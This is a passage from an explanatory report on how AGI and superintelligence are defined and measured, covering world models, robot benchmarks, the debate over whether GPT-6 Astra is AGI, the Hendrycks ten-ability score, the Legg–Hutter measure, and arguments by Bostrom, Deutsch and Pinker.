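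On a real arm, Zholus and colleagues compared RoboJEPA with two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0-FAST and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The success rates were:

| Model | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

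The comparison is loose because RoboJEPA received a picture of the goal while the other two received text. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting partly because the word "lift" is rare in its robot training data. Each approach did well on tasks where the other did badly, and neither performed close to as well as a person, who would succeed at all three tasks nearly every time.

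None of this shows that language models are a dead end. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that recent results from AMI's researchers do not beat the leading language models. In one case, a small JEPA outperformed an older open language model, but on a custom measure rather than a recognized benchmark. RoboJEPA also weakens the case for seeing LeCun's approach as an alternative to scaling, because its predictor is a transformer that improves predictably with more computation. If the approach succeeds, the missing piece may be a different training objective and different data, used with much of the same technology.

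### Do language models already have world models?

The usual reply to LeCun is that language models form world models without anyone building them in. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) by training a small transformer on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They could still read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to match.

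But such models can be badly flawed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on Manhattan taxi routes. The transformer nearly always proposed legal turns, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced detours.

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *From language models to world models*, from France's data protection authority, CNIL, points out that LeCun wants a system that can envisage possible future states as well as represent the world. The Othello result is mainly evidence of representation. ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of envisaging future states, because Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. In a separate test that let Astra run code, it built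 small simulators of the games, including a program that checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize describes notes like Astra's as symbolic world models, and they do what LeCun says a world model should do.

But LeCun's objection is about noisy, continuous data, and ARC-AGI-3 has neither noise nor continuous movement. A few exact rules can completely describe such a game, but not a wet towel or a crowded street. So language models can evidently build and use world models of situations that have a compact description. It remains an open question whether they can do this for the physical world, which matters for AGI only to the extent that AGI has to deal with the physical world.

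### What robots could do in 2026

The current recipe looks weakest in robotics. Schmidhuber's usual example is that no robot does a plumber's work. *The Next Frontier* (2026), Sakana AI's announcement that he is joining the company as an adviser, quotes him as saying that the future of intelligence is "physical AI powered by World Models."

Plumbing combines most of what is difficult for robots. Every house is different, the pipe may be out of sight, and the plumber has to judge by feel how hard to turn a corroded fitting. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Fortune (2026) reports a discussion in which robotics investors and developers agreed that a backflip is easier to program than climbing stairs. A backflip mostly requires a robot to control its own body in empty space, while on stairs it has to keep correcting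 its movements by sight.

General-purpose robots improved quickly. Scientific American describes 15 household challenges devised by the roboticist Benjie Holson, who expected robots to need years to complete them. Within months, a Physical Intelligence robot had completed 11, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter. In April, Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reported on a model that could respond to disruptions and work out moves it had not trained for.

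Even 99% is less impressive over a long job. If a repair takes 50 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole repair without an error with probability

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

A plumber also makes mistakes, but usually notices and corrects them before they cause a flood. Robot demonstrations can be misleading. A reporter told Science Friday that the home robots she had seen were being controlled remotely by a person with a virtual reality headset.

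If a person can do housework through the cameras and arms of those remote-controlled robots, then the hardware is good enough for that housework, and the robots lack the ability to control it themselves. Physical skill is therefore at least partly a cognitive problem.

Lack of data is one possible explanation. RoboJEPA's training set contains 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions. At 12 waking hours a day, that is about a year and a half of experience, spread over a dozen different bodies. Language models had vastly more text to learn from, so someone who believes in scaling can reasonably argue that nobody has properly tried it in robotics. Companies are now collecting recordings of remote-controlled robots and of people doing chores. But an eighteen-month-old toddler has been awake for about as many hours and can pick up almost anything within reach, though evolution gave the toddler a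 head start. If robots keep needing far more experience than companies can collect, sample efficiency will be a missing component for physical work, however well models do in ARC's games.

### Does AGI need a body?

A completely paralyzed person can still be generally intelligent, so general intelligence does not require a working body. It is less obvious whether an AGI must be able to learn to use one. Most people could learn to operate a remote-controlled robot through a headset, which takes perception, prediction and planning. It would be arbitrary to call these skills cognitive when they are used in a video game but not when they are used to move a real arm.

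Whether AGI requires robotics depends on how AGI is defined. Under the definition used here, a system has to match a typical person at most cognitive tasks, so it could fail at controlling robots and still qualify. Genewein and colleagues leave forecasts about general robotics out of their report. ARC Prize sets a stricter standard in its definition of AGI than in its games. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can," which includes plumbing. Some older proposals also require a body. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists one of them, the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

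Schmidhuber's *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026) argues that full self-improvement will require machines that improve their hardware in the physical world as well as their software. An AI that could not build anything itself might still direct people who can, as an engineer does. Its self-improvement would then depend on how fast those people worked, even if it lacked no cognitive ability.

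## Whether AGI has already been built

If AGI already exists, then continual learning, control of a body and the other candidate pieces were either never necessary for it or are no longer missing. Serious claims that it exists date from 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that models such as ChatGPT and Claude had achieved the most important parts of AGI. According to Musser, they based this on the models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They admitted that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but thought that fixing every flaw, including the ones people share, would take superintelligence rather than AGI.

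Agüera y Arcas now calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. He grants that people can lose their speech to brain damage and still be able to do math, play chess and compose music, but he says nothing cleanly separates language from reasoning in a language model.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) that breathless predictions about AGI were nothing new and still weren't true. The models of 2023 would attempt almost any task but did many of them badly. GPT-4's time horizon on METR's software tasks was 3.5 minutes. GPT-4 was general in Agüera y Arcas's sense, but it was not roughly as capable as a typical person.

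### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful case in a comment for *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where the four worked on it together, summarizes their argument, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its main steps. It has roughly four premises:

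1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and individual people have it.
2. It does not require perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has, and it does not require a humanlike mind.
3. We infer intelligence in other people from what they say and do, and we should judge machines the same way.
4. Language models already do at least as well as people we consider generally intelligent.

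Chen and his co-authors support the last premise with three tiers of evidence, and conclude that the leading models meet the first two. The first is ordinary conversation, where judges in a 2025 Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve.

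The second premise lets them dismiss many objections quickly. They reply that people have false memories just as models hallucinate, that models' slow learning doesn't count against them because a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed one, and that the Oracle of Delphi also waited for instructions. Some of these replies are too quick. The chess master already has the skill, whereas an employee often has to learn a new one within weeks. As one commenter on Daily Nous objects, many people think general intelligence includes forming new goals when circumstances change, and the oracle example relies on the unargued assumption that it doesn't.

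The argument depends most on the third premise. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough look-up table could give a good answer to every typed message without being intelligent. Nobody could build such a table, because 100,000 possible tokens allow 10^500 different messages of 100 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that something could behave intelligently without being intelligent. It does show that, but a language model is far too small to store an answer to every message, so the example doesn't settle whether the model's way of producing answers is intelligent.

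Maudlin also argues that it is relevant evidence, not bias, to know that a human produced an answer. This seems right to me​.

In people, cognitive abilities tend to go together, so someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also remember a client's name next week. Psychologists summarize this tendency in a statistical factor called *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this definition. A model can pass the exam and forget the client's name, so passing is weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person.

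*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, reports that people and language models often reached the same verdicts when rating the reliability of the same news sources. But people withheld judgment when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models stayed confident. The paper also dismisses AI solutions to some of Paul Erdős's open problems in mathematics as quick recombinations of known techniques. The proofs of late 2026 are much harder to dismiss that way, though they don't affect the point about judgment.

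### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era." He also said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Huang has an obvious interest in saying so, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026).

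Neither man gave a definition or a test, and Brockman described AGI as more of a mission or spiritual concept. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported back in the spring that Huang and the physicist who invented the term had both recently said AGI was here. At that time, even the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. If the two were right then, Astra's much higher score has little to do with whether AGI exists.

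The AGI Society compared Astra's public results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It found that no test is generally accepted and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed abilities. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain.

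OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of agents. Percentages on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but these scores are far from even. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra then helped to formalize and verify. Finding the proof therefore doesn't count as evidence that Astra is an AGI.

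Marcus answered Huang within hours. As Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports, he complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions." He referred to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had bet on at the end of 2024. They had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

Seven of the tasks are things that some ordinary people or professionals can do:

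- follow a new film
- follow a new novel
- write accurate short biographies
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without invented cases
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check

The other three are a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery. A system that did all of the first seven would still need one of these to reach eight.

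When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks (quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof and its ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that it can do part of the proof and video game tasks. But those tasks cover "any proof" and "almost any game", which is much broader than what these results show.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was very confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, but AGI doesn't require every human ability.

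### A score for ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a percentage score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and 100 means AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which mental test results rise and fall together.

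| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided further. Memory storage, for instance, has 4 points for linking new pieces of information (such as remembering to apply a user's correction later), 3 for recalling the gist of stories and events, and 3 for recalling things exactly. GPT-5 scored zero on all three. Both models also scored zero out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations.

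The website of Hendrycks and colleagues also gives scores for only these two models. Others can grade newer models, because the definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed dataset, but they may disagree about the grades.

The zero for memory storage also depends on what counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows as a "contortion" that hides the lack of real long-term memory, and say much the same about searching external documents. Someone who thinks stored notes can serve as memory would probably give a current agent several points. The equal weights are debatable too, since speed at simple tasks counts for as much as all of mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

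### Nine abilities at 100 and one at 0

Suppose everyone agreed on how to measure each of ten abilities, and a system scored 100 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth. Its average would be 90 and its minimum 0. People who agreed on all the evidence could still disagree about whether the system was an AGI, depending on whether they judged it by its average or its minimum.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia," and they recommend reporting the score in each area along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an extreme deficit in one area usually impairs a person's overall functioning, and that a measure of AGI should reflect this.

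The right rule depends on how many abilities a task needs. Suppose each task needs *k* of the ten, with every combination equally common, and the system fails whenever a task needs the ability it lacks. The share of tasks it can do is then

1 − k/10

The system can do 90% of tasks if each needs one ability, 70% if each needs three, 40% if each needs six, and none if each needs all ten. The 90% matches its average, and the zero matches its minimum. A quiz question may need only one or two abilities, but six months in a job probably needs nearly all of them, so the same system could manage most short tasks but hardly any jobs.

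One compromise is the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. A single zero makes it zero, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage gives it a geometric mean of 0%. One point out of ten there would have raised its geometric mean to about 49%, but its average only from 57% to 58%. The geometric mean is therefore a poor way to track progress, and an average works better.

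An employer who wants to replace a worker should look at the lowest score among the abilities the job needs. If a human colleague can cover for the weakness, the other scores matter more. For some dangers, the highest score matters most, because a system that could design a pandemic virus would be dangerous even if it couldn't follow a film. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore define "pandemic AI" and "cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI, and note that such systems could arrive before it.

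The choice of tasks causes a similar problem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues formally that a system is general only relative to some distribution of tasks, meaning a list of tasks with a weight for each. Success under one set of weights doesn't guarantee success under another, and the paper concludes that AGI timelines have no formal meaning without a stated distribution. Researchers could still set the weights by surveying what typical people do with their minds in a year, but they would have to decide whether to count a job as one task or as thousands.

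*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses six approaches to defining AGI to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on levels of capability, a profile of mental abilities, or efficient learning. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labor, and the sixth approach does not allow yes-or-no answers. One person did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may be out of date.

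Aguilera Briones expects the dispute to continue however much evidence comes in, because calling something intelligent is partly a judgment of its worth. This is probably too pessimistic. A system that had every ability on the list, learned as efficiently as a person and could do most people's jobs would satisfy nearly all the rival definitions. Today's systems meet some definitions but not others largely because their abilities are so uneven.

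### Would a person pass?

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) point out that company definitions of AGI rarely specify which humans to compare AI with. The comparison could be with the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person, or an average. No human would meet the first standard, because nobody is the best at everything.

Many people would also score below 100 on the ten-ability test. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 represents high proficiency in every area, rather than just a college degree. A blind person would lose most of the visual processing points, and someone with severe amnesia would get almost none for memory storage. Hardly anyone could do eight of the Marcus–Brundage tasks.

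A comparison by a commenter on Daily Nous helps the case that AGI has arrived. The commenter likens language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have trouble forming new memories, and says that such deficits don't stop someone from being generally intelligent. Most people would agree about the patients, but a patient who can't form new memories also can't do most jobs without help. "Generally intelligent" can describe either the kind of mind someone has or what that person can get done, and this report defines AGI by what a system can get done.

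By that standard, the best systems of late 2026 have a strong claim to being AGI on tasks that fit into one session and have a clear goal, but a much weaker one on work that depends on months of experience with the same people and problems. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* comment, treats human-level intelligence as a tangle of abilities and answers both yes and no to whether AI has reached it. That is a fair description of current systems, but it would no longer be if their weak areas caught up.

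### Who is moving the goalposts?

People who say AGI has already been built often accuse skeptics of changing the standard whenever a machine meets it. Musser agrees that skeptics used to do this, for example after programs beat people at chess and Go, but thinks the leading laboratories are now trying to erase the boundary instead.

Forrester accuses Marcus, who co-authored the ten-ability definition, of then shifting the debate to the ten tasks in his bet, and says several of them look more like superintelligence. That is a reasonable complaint about the prize-caliber tasks. But the bet is from 2024 and the definition is from 2025, so Marcus did not invent a harder test after seeing Astra.

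Marcus accuses the companies of the opposite, lowering the standard so that they can declare victory early. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he says that AGI should have "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence," which he considers more ambitious than beating most untrained people most of the time. Fletcher and Vu Khan likewise call the companies' definitions political instruments, since each draws attention to what that company wants people to measure.

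Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that recent definitions of AGI, including economic ones, have weakened the term's original meaning, the ability to cope flexibly with new situations. But Gubrud's 1997 definition already included replacing human intelligence in industrial and military operations, so the economic idea is as old as the term.

*AGI is Here*, a post from February 2026, tries to avoid the problem by using the standard its author would have given in 2018, which was that AGI must reason, plan, achieve goals and "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can." It concludes that the models available in early 2026 were a "minimum viable AGI." But the author reconstructed this standard eight years later, and attempting a task is much easier than doing it as well as a person.

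A standard is harder to change when people on both sides write it down in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did. Their tasks are too hard to test for typical human ability, but the same method would work with ordinary jobs and a pass mark based on how well typical people do them.

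## What superintelligence is supposed to add to general intelligence

Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* summarizes the usual story about AI, in which machines are inferior to people for a long time, match them briefly, and then surpass them. Surpassing people could mean beating a typical person, the best person at each task, or the largest organizations people can form. The main definitions of ASI differ mostly in which of these they require.

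### Whom does a superintelligence have to beat?

Bostrom's 1998 definition compares a superintelligence with the best human brains. His later book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of it:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any cognitive system that exists today.
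- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

The last definition is close to circular, but a comparison with animals helps clarify it. A million chimpanzees thinking a million times faster would probably still not invent algebra, so they seem to lack something other than speed and numbers. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. If so, the forms differ more in what they can do immediately than in what they can eventually achieve.

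*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) instead places AI systems on a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or the range of tasks it does that well.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
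| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso (later "Exceptional") | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaZero | None |

A general system gets a rating if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. ASI is the general system at Level 5.

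The percentiles refer to people who already have the skill in question, so "Competent AGI" is more demanding than it sounds. A typical adult cannot translate Finnish or read an X-ray at all, let alone as well as the median translator or radiologist. On specialized tasks, Competent AGI is therefore far above median human ability, although Genewein and colleagues treat the two as the same.

The levels are also unevenly spaced. If skill follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the median, the 99th is about 2.3 above, and the best of a million skilled people is about 4.8 above. Going from Level 4 to Level 5 would then take about as large an improvement as going from Level 2 to Level 4.

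Still, Level 5 only requires a system to beat individuals, and by any margin. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher threshold for ASI. It must reliably outperform, on virtually all tasks, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. It should also be faster, perhaps ten times or more. With 20,000 experts, that means doing better than 200,000 person-years of work within about a year.

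The difference matters because no individual can design a modern airliner. A system that beat every aerospace engineer at that engineer's specialty would meet the Level 5 standard in engineering, but it might still be unable to do the work of a whole aircraft company.

The 2010 limit exists because people keep getting better tools. Without it, the experts could in theory spend their ten years building an ASI and then use that ASI to solve the problem, so no system could ever qualify. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system that performs virtually the same with or without help from a large group of people. They decided against this definition, partly because it could be even harder to meet, by a wide margin, if people working with AI remained useful for a long time.

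This threshold is vivid but nearly impossible to test. OpenAI's agents ran for a combined total of about 100 years on their Navier–Stokes proof. Nobody knows whether 20,000 mathematicians with the tools of 2010 would have found it in a decade, and there may not be 20,000 experts on the subject.

Genewein and colleagues' definitions also leave a large gap between AGI and ASI. A system at the level of a human expert across a broad range of tasks would fall into this gap, though they say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. Nobody has ever been an expert in law, medicine, physics and Finnish all at once, but such a system would not outperform a good specialist at anything. If ASI is AI that "far exceeds humans," this system qualifies only if "humans" means typical people rather than experts.

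### The Legg–Hutter measure

Genewein and colleagues leave AGI and ASI loosely defined because they place both on a continuous scale, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter devised. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

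Here π is the agent, and E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward it gives never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the score is an average in which simpler environments count for more. The weights cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many environments, and Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they observe.

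Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and the last one was chess. A generalist that earns 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in them scores

0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.5 + 0.00098 × 0.1 ≈ 0.128

A program that plays perfect chess but gets no reward elsewhere scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well and usually repeats the best one.

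The formula doesn't refer to people, and its scale has no natural break at the human level or anywhere else below the maximum, which AIXI achieves. Given any two agents with different scores, a third could toss a biased coin at the start and then behave like one or the other. Its expected score would be a weighted average of theirs, and changing the bias could produce any score in between. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would fall on the scale. Much of the brain is specialized for handling human senses, so they suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

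Genewein and colleagues expect progress to be uneven even along a continuous scale, and one new model could skip a large part of that scale.

A line on a continuum can also be useful without marking a natural break. Trucks vary continuously in height, but whether one is taller than four meters matters if it has to pass under a bridge with four meters of clearance. Human ability matters in the same way, because it marks the point at which a machine can do work that previously only a person could do. That point depends on what people can do, not on any feature of intelligence in general.

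### Why nobody can use the formula to find the line

The Legg–Hutter score is impossible to compute. To know that a program is the shortest description of an environment, you have to rule out all the shorter ones, and there is no general method for telling whether a running program will ever finish. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests avoiding this problem by using weights that favor environments a computer can simulate quickly.

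The weights also depend on the *reference machine*, the programming language in which the descriptions are written. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, because a program in the new language can translate from the old one. Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for reasonable languages, but even a few bits can reverse the order of two scores. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the three descriptions might take 4, 6 and 1 bits. The generalist would then score about 0.11 and the chess program 0.5. Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is entirely subjective for this reason. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats a suggestion by Legg and Hutter to pick the reference machine with the fewest internal states. That is a definite rule, but it's hard to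 see why the smallest machine should give the right measure of intelligence.

The formula also gives very high weight to the simplest problems, as *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes, and this problem is more relevant to the line between AGI and ASI. An ordinary office job involves a world with languages, laws and customers. If describing that world takes a million bits, all office tasks together have a weight of roughly 2^(−1,000,000) at most. The difference between a mediocre manager and a brilliant one would then appear about 300,000 decimal places into the score, unless it also affected much simpler tasks. The measure therefore almost ignores the abilities people have in mind when they talk about superintelligence.

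Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally, and mention limiting it to tasks of human interest. That would help, but someone would have to choose the tasks and their weights, which is the problem that *The Relativity of AGI* raises for every claim about general intelligence. Their main point, that the scale is continuous, still holds whichever tasks they choose, because the coin-tossing argument works for any weighted average of expected scores.

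### Four hard cases

AlphaGo is the easiest case to classify. It plays Go better than nearly anyone but plays nothing else, so all three definitions exclude it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that it is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI" in the grid's terms. A system that was superhuman at mathematics, programming and a thousand games, but mediocre at everything else, would be harder to place, because the grid has only a narrow column and a general one. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between them, where the best systems of 2026, with their uneven abilities, seem to belong.

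A university with several thousand researchers outperforms any individual at most intellectual work. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excludes organizations. His 2014 definition of collective superintelligence allows them but compares them with the best cognitive systems that exist today, so no present university can qualify. An AI that could do everything a university does would outperform every individual at nearly all cognitive tasks, which makes it an ASI on the grid. Genewein and colleagues would not call it one, because a group several times larger than the university would outperform it.

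This case could arise in practice. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can collectively do more than any single model. Whether such a society would count as an AGI or an ASI would depend heavily on whether it is compared with a person or an organization.

A person using AI can do things that no person could do in 2010. If the comparison group may use current AI, every improvement in AI also raises the standard that AI has to meet. The standard would be far too low if the group could use no tools at all, because people cannot reliably do long division without writing it down. Genewein and colleagues' 2010 cutoff is a sensible compromise, although it has odd results. In chess, for example, an ASI would have to beat experts using 2010 chess programs, which were already better than any human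 player.

Calling a person and an AI together superintelligent does not show what each contributes. Someone who copies out an ASI's answers, for example, contributes nothing. To find out whether the person adds anything, you could compare the pair with the AI alone, as in the definition that Genewein and colleagues rejected.

A human mind running a thousand times faster is what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence. Over a weekend, it would have five and a half years to study, enough to learn most professions. In a year, it could become something close to the broad expert that falls between AGI and ASI, if it didn't forget earlier professions while learning new ones.

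It would still fall far short of Genewein and colleagues' threshold. In a calendar year it would have 1,000 years to think, while the 20,000 experts have 200,000 years between them. It would lose no time to meetings, but that is unlikely to make up a factor of 200. It would also spend most of its time waiting. For example, it would have 500 days to think while a cell culture grew for 12 hours.

The Legg–Hutter measure gives no credit for speed. The agent and the environment take turns, and the agent can take as long as it needs on each turn, so a faster mind that makes the same moves gets the same score. Anyone who counts speed as a form of superintelligence therefore needs a different measure, such as one with deadlines.

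### Could an AI understand things that people never could?

Most of what these definitions add to AGI is more of something, such as speed, breadth, or the number of experts it can beat. Quality superintelligence is supposed to be different, and the physicist David Deutsch denies that it is possible in the sense many people imagine. His argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) goes roughly like this:

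1. Any general-purpose computer can run every program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. Human beings have a similar universality in explanation. Whatever can be explained, a person can in principle come to understand.
3. People can make up for limited speed and memory with tools, from paper to computers.

An AI could therefore be faster than us and remember more, but it could never surpass us in the way we surpass chimpanzees. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch calls himself a computer program but says he isn't running an algorithm in the usual sense. An algorithm solves a problem that someone has already defined, whereas a person thinking about a problem may decide that it has no solution.

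The first premise is a standard result, but it doesn't establish the second, because being able to execute any program is different from being able to understand any idea. A person with enough time and paper could carry out every calculation in a large language model and would not need to understand anything the model wrote. A model with a trillion weights needs about two trillion operations for each token, so at one operation per second the first token would take about 63,000 years.

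Deutsch's better evidence is the history of science. Evolution did not prepare people for quantum mechanics, but some people understand it, and nobody has found an explanation that people are permanently unable to grasp. However, it is hard to say how we would recognize one, since it might look to us just like an unsolved problem.

Bounded memory is the main difficulty for the third premise. A general-purpose computer in theory has unlimited memory, and with a fixed amount it can't run some programs. Paper gives people more storage but doesn't let them think about more at once, and psychologists estimate that people can hold only about four unfamiliar items in mind at a time. Someone who read one step per second during working hours would need almost 1,400 years to finish an explanation with ten billion steps, even if every step were easy. A thousand people could split up the steps and check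 them in less than two years, but none of them would understand the whole explanation. Deutsch could reply that a good explanation can usually be made shorter, which has often been true but isn't guaranteed.

**Speed** raises a similar problem. If an AI has a new idea every minute and people need a week to understand each one, they can understand any particular idea but will never catch up. This is only a difference of degree, but for someone supervising the AI it is nearly as bad as a difference in kind.

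**Comprehension** has been easier in chess than one might expect. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that experts can make sense of most of AlphaZero's moves. The incomprehensible ones are rare, and many become clear once experts play out a few variations. A move counts as comprehensible here if experts can name the advantages and drawbacks that make it a top candidate, even if they can't say why it is better than the next candidate. Experts still lose to AlphaZero, since finding a good move is much harder than understanding it afterward.

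So Deutsch may be right that no idea is permanently beyond human understanding, but this would not rule out any of the definitions of ASI above, because they all concern what a system can do in a limited time. On his view, the difference between Einstein and an average physicist is also only one of degree, and nobody concludes that it is unimportant.

### Pinker's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a different argument against the idea of superintelligence in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). In a passage that Alexander quotes in his reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Pinker complains that people who fear AI treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" and extend it from animals to dull people to smart people and finally to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience." He says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems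 and bad at others, and that it is limited by knowledge it can get only through observation and experiment.

Pinker continued the dispute in November in a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In the satirical *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker a point for "calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir," and asks of Alexander's smarter-than-human machine, "Smarter at what?" In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) likewise argues that the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts "has never been earned."

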